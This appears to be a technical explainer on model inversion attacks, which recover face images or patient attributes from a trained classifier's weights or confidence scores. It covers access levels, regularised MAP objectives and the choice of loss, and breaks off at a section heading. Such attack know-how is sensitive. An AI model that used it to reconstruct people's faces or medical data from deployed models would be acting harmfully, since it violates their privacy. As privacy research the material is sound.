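# Regularised model inversion: reconstructing a class from a classifier's confidence scores

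## What model inversion is and what the attacker has

Model inversion is a technique for recovering information about a machine-learning model's training data from the trained model. In its most studied form, the model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes, and the aim is to find out what the training examples of one class looked like. When the classifier recognises faces, each class is a person, and a successful inversion gives a picture of that person's face to someone who never had any of the original photographs. Security researchers therefore treat model inversion as an attack on privacy and call whoever carries it out the attacker.

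The term "model inversion" goes back to *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), in which Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues used a drug-dosing formula to infer patients' genetic markers. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to images in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, recovering recognisable faces from small face-recognition models. Face recognition has been the usual test case since then. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on deep neural networks, now covers more than 130 papers up to April 2026.

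### A classifier for forty faces

The University of Cambridge hosts a small, old collection of face photographs, with ten greyscale pictures of each of 40 people. Each picture measures 92 by 112 pixels, so a computer can store it as a list $x$ of 10,304 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier for this collection is a function that takes such a list and returns one of the 40 names.

In their 2015 paper Fredrikson and colleagues trained several classifiers on these faces, using seven pictures of each person and keeping three back as a test. The simplest of them, softmax regression, has one weight per pixel for each person $k$, collected in a list $w_k$, and a constant $b_k$. It multiplies every pixel by its weight and adds up the results:

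$$z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$$

The number $z_k$ is the logit for person $k$. It can be any number, positive or negative, and it means little until one compares it with the other 39. A function called the softmax makes the comparison by turning all the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows person $k$, and the name with the highest confidence is the predicted label. Suppose one person's logit is 5 and the other 39 are 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, that person's confidence is 148/(148 + 39), or 0.79. If the logit rises to 8, the confidence rises to 0.99. Softmax regression misclassified 7.5% of the test pictures. Deeper networks have many layers between the pixels and the logits, but most image classifiers also end with one logit per class and a softmax.

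The classifier's confidences over the 40 names add up to 1 for any input, including a photograph of a stranger or a teapot. A high confidence means that the classifier scores one class much higher than the other 39, so an input that isn't a face can also get a high confidence.

One more quantity is needed. Take a picture and a person $c$, and work out for each pixel how fast the confidence $p_c$ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The 10,304 answers form the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input. Training uses a different gradient, one that holds the pictures fixed and shows how to change the weights; inversion holds the weights fixed and changes the picture. For softmax regression the gradient of the logarithm of the confidence has a simple form:

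$$\nabla_x \log p_c(x) = w_c - \sum_j p_j(x)\, w_j$$

This is person $c$'s weights minus the average of everyone's weights, where each person counts in proportion to the classifier's current confidence in them. Where person $c$'s weight for a pixel is above that average, brightening the pixel raises the classifier's confidence in $c$. A deep network has no such short formula, but standard software computes the corresponding numbers by working back through the layers.

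### What the attacker is after

The attacker picks a classifier, the target model, and one of its classes, the target class, and tries to produce an input that shows what the class looks like. This input is called the reconstruction. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) states the goal as recovering a representative point of the class's training data, which is a weaker aim than recovering a particular photograph. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses "recovery" for a representative image and "reconstruction" for a specific input, though most writers use "reconstruction" for both. An input that is typical of a class without matching any one training example is a class prototype.

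How much a prototype reveals about an individual depends on what the class contains. If the class is a person, all its training pictures show the same face, so a typical picture of the class is a picture of that person, whom the attacker may have known only by name. If the class is a diagnosis, its training scans come from many patients. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists medical imaging among the exposed settings because a reconstruction could reveal sensitive facts about the class or about a patient. A typical scan of a common disease probably identifies nobody. A rare condition for which the hospital had only a handful of scans is more worrying, since a prototype of three patients resembles each of them much more closely.

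### What the attacker has

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues considered an attacker who is an ordinary customer of a machine-learning service, using its public interface without breaking into the server or seeing the training data. Companies at the time let users publish models in marketplaces, either for download or for queries only. Later work has refined this distinction into three levels of access.

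With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute the logits, the confidences and the gradient for any input. With confidence access, the attacker can only send in an input and read the list of confidences. With label-only access, the attacker gets back only the predicted name. In the 40-face example, one step of a white-box search yields 10,304 partial derivatives, while a confidence query yields 40 numbers and a label query yields one name out of 40. Confidence access and label-only access both count as black-box access, but usage varies. The black-box interface of the 2015 paper returned confidences along with the label, and Kahla and colleagues use "blackbox" only for that case. They argue that label-only access is more realistic because a public service doesn't need to expose raw confidences, and they gave the first inversion algorithm that works without confidences.

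The attack is much slower without the gradient. An attacker with confidence access can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly up and down and measuring how the confidence changes, but this takes two queries per pixel, or about 20,600 queries for a single step. Fredrikson and colleagues did this successfully against softmax regression. For their two larger networks, at about 70 milliseconds a query, they estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days per face, compared with 11 to 22 minutes using exact gradients. Most later work on black-box attacks looks for ways to avoid making so many queries.

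Even an attacker who has the weights may not have a useful gradient. Engineers often shrink a trained network by rounding its numbers to a few bits. A rounded number stays the same under a tiny change of input, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. When Liu and Zhu applied a strong white-box method to two palmprint recognisers in 8-bit form, the gradient was zero for one and unavailable for the other. Rounding does not block attackers who rely on queries in the same way, because they don't need that gradient.

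Besides access to the classifier, the attacker has some prior knowledge. Kahla and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task, which is usually clear from the labels, and can therefore collect public data of the same kind. For a face recogniser, these are photographs of other people, which are easy to find online and show what faces look like in general. Kahla and colleagues also require that no person appear in both the public and the private data, because if the target's own photographs were public, a good likeness could come from them and would be weak evidence of what the classifier leaks. Zhou and colleagues treat inversion with no prior knowledge as a limiting case, and note that even the pioneering studies gave the attacker something to start from. Some researchers assume that the attacker has more, such as a damaged record of the target. One attack in the 2015 paper, for example,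 starts from a blurred photograph.

The experiments that dominate current work assume a well-equipped attacker. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, describe the usual high-resolution set-up as white-box access, substantial auxiliary data and an image generator, and regard it as a test under a powerful adversary. They add that such a test gives only a lower bound on what a model exposes, since a low success rate may mean either that the model is private or that the attack failed.

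### From trying every value to following a score

The 2014 study concerned a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, rather than a face recogniser. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. A research consortium had published a linear formula that predicts the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and genes. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted such a formula to 2,644 patients, held back 853 more, and asked whether someone who knew a patient's dose and basic demographics could run the formula in reverse to infer the patient's gene variants. The attacker also knew how common each attribute value was among the patients and how large the formula's errors tended to be.

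VKORC1 comes in only three combinations, so the attacker can try them all. The attacker writes out every complete patient record that agrees with the known facts, once for each combination, and feeds each record to the formula. A record earns more weight if its predicted dose lies close to the patient's real dose, and if the values that the attacker had to fill in are common ones. The attacker then adds up the weights for each combination and picks the heaviest. In symbols, the weight of a candidate value $v$ for the unknown attribute $t$ is

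$$\sum_{x' :\; x'_t = v,\; x'_K = x_K} \pi\big(y, f(x')\big) \prod_i p_i(x'_i)$$

where $x_K$ stands for the known attributes, $y$ for the real dose, $f(x')$ for the predicted dose, $\pi$ for the probability of the real dose given the predicted one, and $p_i$ for the frequency of each attribute value. The product treats the attributes as independent of one another, because the attacker knows only how common each value is on its own. Under that assumption no other guess does better on average. Where attributes in fact go together strongly, it can go wrong.

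Always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination is right for 36% of patients. The inversion did up to 22 percentage points better, and came within about 5 points of a model trained directly to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither the inversion nor the directly trained model did better than guessing. The inversion was slightly more accurate for patients in the formula's training data, by about 3 points for VKORC1. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes the results for patients inside and outside the training data as almost identical, which is mostly accurate. Nearly all of what the attacker gained came from a general relationship between gene and dose, which also holds for people outside the training data.

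Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020), in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models*, call this kind of attack attribute inference. The attacker has a known person's record with one field missing, and the guess for that field is either right or wrong. They call the face problem typical instance reconstruction. There the attacker has only a class, and the result can count as a success without being close to any specific training example.

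The attacker's level of access matters in attribute inference too. In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues ran the try-every-value method on a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, to infer whether respondents to a large US social survey had watched X-rated films. With query access, 39% of the "yes" guesses were correct. The downloadable version of the tree also listed how many training respondents reached each branch. With those counts, every "yes" guess was correct, but the attacker found under 1% of the people who had answered yes.

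An attacker cannot try every possible picture, because with 256 grey levels and 10,304 pixels the number of possible images has nearly 25,000 digits. Instead, the attacker starts from some picture, reads the target model's score for the target class, changes the picture so that the score goes up, and repeats. This report calls such attacks "score-based" because the search is guided by a score, which may be a logit, a confidence or some quantity computed from them. (In work on diffusion models, a family of image generators, "score" has an unrelated technical meaning, the gradient of the log-density of the data.) The search depends on the output shifting when the input changes slightly. *Robust Privacy* (2026) identifies this sensitivity as a key enabler of these attacks and sets out to mask it. Some attackers avoid a separate search for each class by querying the model with many public images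 and training a second network to turn the model's outputs back into pictures in a single pass.

### Related attacks

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can be sensitive if, for example, the data come from a clinic for one disease. Class inversion does not give the attacker a specific record to check for membership.

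Gradient inversion is an attack on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in gradients while each device keeps its own data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how the attacker sees those gradients and searches for inputs, and often labels, that would have produced them. The attacker uses this evidence from training to try to recover the particular examples behind one update, whereas a score-based attacker works on the finished classifier.

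Face recognition systems that have no fixed list of people carry the risk that an attacker will decode a stored embedding. Such a system turns each face into a short list of numbers, called an embedding or template, and compares these lists. In *LBFTI* (2026), the attacker has one person's template, for instance from a leaked database, and trains a network to turn it back into a face. The attacker therefore starts from a record of that person and has no class or class score. *DiffMI* (2025) stresses that operators often store embeddings unencrypted because they believe them harmless, and that people can't replace a face as they would a password.

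For class inversion, researchers usually report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, the evaluator, assigns to the target class. They disagree about what this figure means. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, find that many reconstructions counted as successes do not look like the target person, while Smith and colleagues find that the usual evaluator can also understate what leaks.

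## The objective: a score term plus a prior term

An attacker who only follows the score upward usually ends up with a picture that looks like static, even though the target model assigns it to the target class with near certainty. The usual remedy is to look for a picture that scores well and also resembles a real photograph. Zhou and colleagues write this search as a single minimisation:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; L(f(x), c) + \lambda R(x)$$

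Here $x$ is a candidate picture and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of pictures that the attacker allows. For the 40-face classifier, $\mathcal{X}$ contains all lists of 10,304 numbers between 0 and 1. $f(x)$ is the target model's output and $c$ is the target class. $L$ is the score term, which is small when the target model scores $x$ highly for $c$. A common choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_c(x)$, which is 0 at a confidence of 1, about 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5, and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. $R$ is the prior term, which is small for realistic pictures and large for unrealistic ones. The trade-off parameter $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts relative to $L$. At $\lambda = 2$, a change that raises $R$ by one unit reduces the sum only if it lowers $L$ by more than two. "Arg min" means the $x$ at which the sum is smallest, and that $x^*$ is the reconstruction.

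Notation varies between papers. To see what a network had learned about each class, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit minus $\lambda\|x\|^2$, where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. This is the same as minimising the negative logit plus the penalty. Others put the weight on the score term, as in *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019), which multiplies it by 100 and leaves the prior term unweighted. Dividing the whole sum by 100 doesn't move its minimum, so in the notation used here its $\lambda$ is 0.01. According to *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025), several recent methods that search the pixels directly differ mainly in their choice of $R$.

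### Why a high score does not settle the picture

In softmax regression, each of the 40 logits is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the attacker changes the picture by a pattern $d$ with $w_k \cdot d = 0$ for every person $k$, the logits stay the same, and so do the confidences. These conditions are 40 equations in 10,304 unknowns, so the picture can change in at least 10,264 independent directions without changing the output.

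*Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019), an introduction to the mathematics of medical scanning, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to recover three numbers from measurements of $x_1 + x_3$, $x_2 - x_3$ and $x_1 + x_2$. The true numbers are 1, 1 and 2, and the slightly noisy measurements are 3, −1 and 2.1. From three different starting points, a standard solver returned (1.70, 0.37, 1.33), (1.37, 0.70, 1.67) and (−2.30, 4.37, 5.33), all with the same squared error of 0.0033. The third quantity is the sum of the other two, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns, and adding any multiple of (1, −1, −1) to a solution gives another that fits equally well.

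The same thing happens in deep networks, although they aren't linear. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, point out that the inputs sharing one value of a smooth function of $d$ pixels form a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions, provided the gradient is nowhere zero on it. They followed such a surface step by step from a photograph of a goose towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the move along the gradient and added a small nudge to restore any lost confidence. The final picture looks like a terrier to people, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. They repeated this for every pairing of five photographs from five classes, with similar results. This is a problem for inversion, because a picture can get high confidence for one person and show someone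 else.

Another problem with a linear score is that it has no maximum. If the score is $w \cdot x + b$, adding $tw$ to the picture raises it by $t\|w\|^2$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result for deep networks that compute a linear function in each of finitely many regions. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a growing constant drives the confidence for some class towards 1.

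Real pixels have limits, as Hein and colleagues note, so their theorem does not apply directly to images. But limits alone don't help much. When every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, a linear score is highest when pixels with positive weights are white and pixels with negative weights are black, so the image shows only the signs of the weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, found a similar effect in deep networks, where pixels tended to reach the hard limit when it was the only constraint on their values.

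Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that jumps when the data change slightly. Inversion by score alone can have no solution or more than one, depending on the score and on the limits. A step that raises the score also often leads away from realistic images. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) compares the gradients of the inversion loss with the directions in which an image generator can vary its pictures, and reports that in ordinarily trained classifiers the two often differ by a large angle. This is not surprising, because training adjusts a classifier only on natural images, and Mahendran and Vedaldi describe such networks as essentially "unspecified" anywhere else.

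A good prior term can make the best answer unique, but it doesn't make that answer easy to find. With a deep network, the objective usually has many local minima, and a downhill search stops at whichever one it reaches. Researchers therefore often run the search from several starting points.

### The same formula from Bayes' rule

So far the prior term looks like a patch. Probability theory gives a reason for it, and also a particular value for $\lambda$. Let $p(x)$ be the density of pictures, which is high for kinds of pictures that are common and low for kinds that are rare. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the density among pictures of person $c$ only, and $p(c)$ the share of all pictures that show $c$. The attacker would like to know $p(x \mid c)$, whereas the classifier estimates $p(c \mid x)$, the probability that a given picture shows $c$. Bayes' rule connects them:

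$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(c)$$

The last term is the same for every picture, so it doesn't affect which picture is most probable. Maximising the rest gives the most probable picture given the class, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Flipping the signs turns this into the objective above, with $L = -\log p(c \mid x)$, $R = -\log p(x)$ and $\lambda = 1$. Under this reading, dropping the prior term treats every allowed picture, including static, as equally common.

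As Fang and colleagues point out, the 2014 warfarin attack was already a MAP estimate, with the dose fit as its score term and the attribute frequencies as its prior. That attack summed over all the unknown values, which is infeasible for images, so an image attacker searches for a single maximum of the objective.

Simonyan and colleagues' penalty comes out of this as a special case. Suppose that each pixel, measured as a deviation from the average picture, varies independently of the others and follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

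$$-\log p(x) = \frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

which is the squared $\ell_2$ penalty with weight $1/(2\sigma^2)$. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a weight of 2, and one of 0.25 gives a weight of 8, so the less the pixels vary, the heavier the penalty. As a model of faces this is crude, since a picture drawn at random from such a prior is itself static. The penalty keeps pixel values moderate, and it has no preference for neighbouring pixels that match.

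### An example with two pixels

The whole argument fits into a picture with two pixels, if they can take any value. Say that pictures of person $c$ scatter around the point $\mu = (3, 4)$ with standard deviation 1 in every direction, that pictures of everyone else scatter in the same way around $(0, 0)$, and that half of all pictures show $c$. As a score, take the logarithm of how many times more common a picture is among those of $c$ than among the others. This is the log-likelihood ratio:

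$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \mu\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 12.5$$

The squares cancel, leaving a linear score with both defects described above. The points (3, 4), (7, 1) and (−1, 7) all score 12.5, as does every other point on the line through them. The point (30, 40) scores 237.5, although almost no pictures of anyone lie near it.

Now add the Gaussian prior of the other people and maximise $S(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x\|^2$. At the maximum the slope is zero, so $\mu - \lambda x = 0$, and

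$$x^* = \mu / \lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the reconstruction is (3, 4), the average picture of $c$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0, the reconstruction moves outward along the same line without bound. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives exactly the average here because $S$ is defined as $\log p(x \mid c)$ minus the log density of everyone else's pictures, so adding that log density back leaves $\log p(x \mid c)$.

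This is a different route from the one through Bayes' rule. There, $\log p(c \mid x)$ went together with the density of all pictures, including those of $c$. The log-likelihood ratio goes together with the density of everyone else's. It is easy to mix the two up, and in the two-pixel example the cost of doing so is plain:

| Score | Prior density | Reconstruction at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\log p(c \mid x)$ | all pictures | (3, 4) |
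| $S(x)$ | everyone else's pictures | (3, 4) |
| $S(x)$ | all pictures | (6, 8), very nearly |
| $\log p(c \mid x)$ | everyone else's pictures | (1.5, 2) |

At (6, 8) the evidence for $c$ has been counted twice, once in the score and once in a density that already includes $c$'s own pictures. At (1.5, 2) the evidence has too little weight, because $\log p(c \mid x)$ can't rise above 0. Once the confidence is high, moving towards $\mu$ adds little to the score, while the prior still pulls towards the other group. The search stops halfway between the two groups, where the confidence is only 0.5.

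An attacker who can read the confidences can compute either score, since $\log\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$ equals the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant whenever the confidences are correct. The prior is harder to match. Zhang and colleagues pair $\log p(c \mid x)$ with a prior learned from photographs of strangers. Those photographs include none of the target, so the prior is closer to the density of everyone else. How far this shifts a reconstruction in a real face space depends on how much the target differs from other people, which a two-pixel example can't show.

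### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires the classifier's confidence to equal the true probability $p(c \mid x)$ for each picture $x$. The classifier must therefore be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 belong to the class, but calibration is not enough. A program that ignores the picture and gives each of 40 equally common people a confidence of 0.025 is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could learn a face from it. The search also visits pictures far from the training data, where there is little reason to expect the confidence to be correct.

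Trained networks are often not calibrated even in the ordinary sense. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) discuss this in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* and treat the target model as only an approximation of the true probabilities. In the two-pixel example, if an overconfident classifier reports $2S(x)$ instead of $S(x)$, the reconstruction at $\lambda = 1$ moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and setting $\lambda = 2$ moves it back. Wang and colleagues use the weight $\lambda$ to correct for an overconfident or underconfident score, and also for a prior that the attacker doesn't trust. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives Bayes' rule unchanged.

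The other assumption is that $R$ is the negative log density of inputs. For a classifier with a fixed list of names, the relevant density covers only pictures of the people on that list, because the confidences add up to 1 over those names. The attacker, however, has photographs of other people. Wang and colleagues therefore make the weaker assumption that both sets of pictures lie close to the same thin surface within the space of all images, one that a single generator can cover, but may be spread over it differently. This seems reasonable for celebrities and the general public, but would be much less so if the public photographs came from a different kind of camera.

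Even if both assumptions hold, the MAP estimate depends on how the image is represented. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior favours no value. If we store $u = x^2$ instead, the density of $u$ is $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, which is highest near 0, so the same prior now favours black. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, consider this dependence probably a more convincing objection to MAP estimation than the complaint in the literature that its results don't follow the prior distribution. Attackers can avoid the problem by drawing samples from $p(x \mid c)$ instead of maximising it.

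Gribonval and Nikolova also warn that using a penalty does not imply believing in the corresponding prior density, because the penalty can be useful for other reasons. Their example is the penalty on the sum of absolute values, which engineers use to recover signals that are mostly zeros. This penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, but signals drawn from a Laplace distribution are typically not close to mostly zeros. When signals do follow that distribution, and the measurements are few and nearly free of noise, a quadratic penalty gives better results. So Bayes' rule is a good reason to include a prior term, but a weaker reason to insist on a particular $R$ or on $\lambda = 1$.

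### A limit instead of a price

Another way to set up the search is to put a ceiling on the prior term and take the highest-scoring picture below it:

$$\text{maximise } S(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(x) \le t$$

In the two-pixel example with $R(x) = \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, a ceiling of $t = 12.5$ allows all points within a distance of 5 from the origin. The score rises fastest in the direction of $\mu$, so the best allowed point is where that direction meets the circle, at (3, 4) again. A weight of $\lambda$ corresponds to a ceiling of $t = 12.5/\lambda^2$. The trade-off parameter $\lambda$ is therefore the rate at which the attacker's best score increases as the ceiling is raised.

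The correspondence always holds in one direction. Lorenz and Worliczek (2012), in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes*, prove that if the weighted sum has a unique minimiser $x^*$, then $x^*$ also solves the problem with the ceiling set at $R(x^*)$. Any other picture that stayed under this ceiling and scored at least as well would have a weighted sum no larger than that of $x^*$, contradicting the uniqueness of $x^*$.

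The converse can fail. Lorenz and Worliczek give an example with one unknown, where the misfit to the data is $1 - 4x^3 + 3x^4$ and the penalty is $|x + 1|$. Under the ceiling $|x + 1| \le 1$, the misfit is smallest at $x = 0$. No positive weight on the penalty gives $x = 0$, because the misfit curve is flat there while the penalty slopes, so a small step to the left always lowers the sum. When both terms are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, some positive weight does give the ceiling's answer, apart from edge cases. *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* treats the two forms as practically equivalent, which is fair for most convex problems in medical scanning. A deep classifier's score is not convex and flattens out where the confidence nears 1, so an attacker who tries many values of $\lambda$ may miss pictures that a ceiling would have found.

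One can also look for the most realistic picture whose score reaches some minimum. Lorenz and Worliczek suggest choosing a formulation based on prior knowledge, with a limit on $R$ if one knows roughly how regular the true answer is and a limit on the misfit if one knows how noisy the data are. Some researchers combine a penalty with a limit. Mahendran and Vedaldi, for example, penalise large pixel values and forbid them beyond a certain point.

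### Deblurring without a photograph

Scientists used objectives of this form to solve inverse problems long before anyone used one to attack a classifier. An inverse problem involves recovering a cause from its observed effect when the process linking them is known. For a blurred photograph, the observation is $z = Ay + \text{noise}$, where $y$ is the sharp picture and $A$ is the blur. In *Total Deep Variation*, Kobler, Effland and colleagues (2020) recover $y$ by minimising a data term plus a regulariser over candidate images $x$. They identify these terms with $-\log p(z \mid x)$ and $-\log p(x)$, as in the MAP reading of model inversion.

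Class inversion differs from deblurring in its data. A blurred photograph is a measurement of one particular scene, so there is a right answer, even if the blur has destroyed part of it, and the noise in the camera indicates how closely a candidate should match. Class inversion has no such measurement, because the attacker chooses the label. Simonyan and colleagues describe their own class pictures as "not specific to any particular image".

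Mahendran and Vedaldi use one framework for both kinds of problem and change only the score term. To recover a particular picture, they minimise the distance between the network's internal response to the candidate and its recorded response to the original. To picture a class, they drop the recorded response and increase one output. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) includes an attack of the first kind, in which the attacker has the intermediate values that a network computed from a real input. The objective combines the candidate's mismatch with those values, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and a weak pull towards uniform grey. The prior terms would work equally well in an attack on a class, but here the result is an estimate of one actual input.

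A name chosen from a list of 40 carries only about 5.3 bits of information, far too little to describe a face. The rest of a reconstructed face has to come from the target model's weights or from the prior. If the reconstructed face has glasses, we cannot tell from the objective alone whether they came from the weights or the prior.

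## The score term: which number is maximised, and how much of it the attacker sees

A reconstruction gets all its information from the target model's weights through the score term. An attacker with white-box access can build this term from the confidence, the logit or a comparison of several logits. The choice matters a great deal. In one experiment, changing only the score term raised an attack's accuracy from 31% to 79%. An attacker without the weights has fewer options and must query the model to learn how the score changes.

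### Raising one logit or lowering the rest

When Simonyan and colleagues made their class pictures in 2013, they maximised the logit and left out the softmax, because a search can raise a class's confidence by lowering the logits of the other classes. In the 40-face example, raising one person's logit from 5 to 8 took the confidence from 0.79 to 0.99. Lowering the other 39 logits from 0 to −3 has the same effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the picture then contains less evidence for the other 39 people and no more evidence for the target. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the confidence, and the class stood out less clearly.

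Maximising a single logit also has a weakness, because adding 3 to all 40 logits raises the attacker's score but leaves every confidence unchanged. This is a smaller problem in practice. Training with cross-entropy changes the last layer's 40 lists of weights by amounts that add up to zero, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, shrinks their average. The average logit therefore tends to stay near 0, and a high logit usually stands well above the others.

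### Score terms and their gradients

The table lists five common score terms, each written as a loss to minimise. The last three columns give the gradient of each loss with respect to the target logit $z_c$ at three levels of confidence, for a classifier with 40 classes. A gradient of −1 means a small rise in the logit lowers the loss by the same amount. In the last row, $\bar z$ is the average of all the logits.

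| Score term | Formula | $p_c = 0.01$ | $p_c = 0.5$ | $p_c = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $1 - p_c$ | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.001 |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_c$ | −0.99 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Logit | $-z_c$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Max-margin | $-z_c + \max_{j \neq c} z_j$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy with smoothing of −0.05 | $-\log p_c - 0.05\,(z_c - \bar z)$ | −1.04 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

Fredrikson and colleagues minimised $1 - p_c$ in 2015. With respect to the class's logit, the gradient of this loss is $-p_c(1 - p_c)$. This is tiny when $p_c$ is near 0 or 1, so a search that starts from a picture with a very low score barely moves. Cross-entropy has the gradient $-(1 - p_c)$, which is large at first but shrinks as confidence rises. At a confidence of 0.999 it is a thousandth of the logit loss's gradient, which is always $-1$. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek and colleagues, 2022)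 describes how this hampers a search through generated faces, which change visibly mainly while the score is low, before the gradient vanishes.

Cross-entropy and the max-margin loss are closer relatives than the table suggests. Let $m$ be the log-odds of the target class:

$$m = \log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

Cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the picture is

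$$\nabla_x(-\log p_c) = -(1 - p_c)\, \nabla_x m$$

At any picture, then, minimising cross-entropy and maximising the log-odds lead in the same direction, and only the length of the gradient differs. The max-margin loss replaces the logarithm of the sum with the largest rival logit, which changes the value by at most $\log 39$, or about 3.7. This loss is therefore close to the log-likelihood ratio of the two-pixel example, apart from a constant.

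A shrinking gradient slows any search with a fixed step size. It also increases the relative influence of the prior term, whose gradient does not shrink with it. Under cross-entropy, a fixed $\lambda$ therefore weights realism more heavily as the confidence rises, so the same $\lambda$ has different effects with different score terms. The shrinkage matters less to an attacker who uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes and so compensates for much of a gradual decline.

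Struppek and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u - v\|^2}{(1 - \|u\|^2)(1 - \|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the classifier's output, scaled to a length below 1, and $v$ has 0.9999 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else, because an exact 1 would make the denominator zero. If the only non-zero entry of $u$ is $a$, in the target's place, a small step of size $\delta$ towards the target shortens the distance by $2\delta/(1 - a^2)$, which is $2.7\delta$ at $a = 0.5$ and about $100\delta$ at $a = 0.99$. The gradient with respect to the output therefore grows as the output approaches the target, which offsets the fading. When Struppek and colleagues attacked ten classes with each loss, the Poincaré gradient was still present at scores where the cross-entropy gradient had begun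 to vanish.

The max-margin loss comes from *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), in which Yuan and colleagues compared it with the cross-entropy and Poincaré losses on the first 100 people of a celebrity classifier. The cross-entropy gradient soon fell to nearly zero, and the max-margin gradient shrank less than the Poincaré gradient. The Poincaré loss also hardly changed during the search, so the attacker could learn little from it about the search's progress. The target logit kept rising under the max-margin loss but levelled off under the other two.

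The last row of the table is the most recent of the five. Smith and colleagues adapted it from a defence. Label smoothing is a training method that moves a share $\alpha$ of each example's label away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With a negative $\alpha$ the correct class gets a label above 1 and the others get labels slightly below 0:

$$q_c = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{K} \text{ for } j \neq c, \qquad L = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j$$

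The gradient on the target logit is $p_c - q_c$. With $\alpha = -0.05$ and 40 classes, $q_c$ is about 1.049, so the gradient always stays below about −0.049. In terms of the logits, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy minus 0.05 times the target logit's lead over the average logit, as in the table. This loss, like the logit loss, has no minimum, because the lead can grow without limit.

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) proposed training the target model with negative smoothing to protect it. The gradients of such a model are unstable, with consecutive steps pointing in quite different directions. They stayed unstable when cross-entropy replaced the Poincaré loss, so the instability came from the model and not from the attacker's loss.

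### How much the choice of loss changes the result

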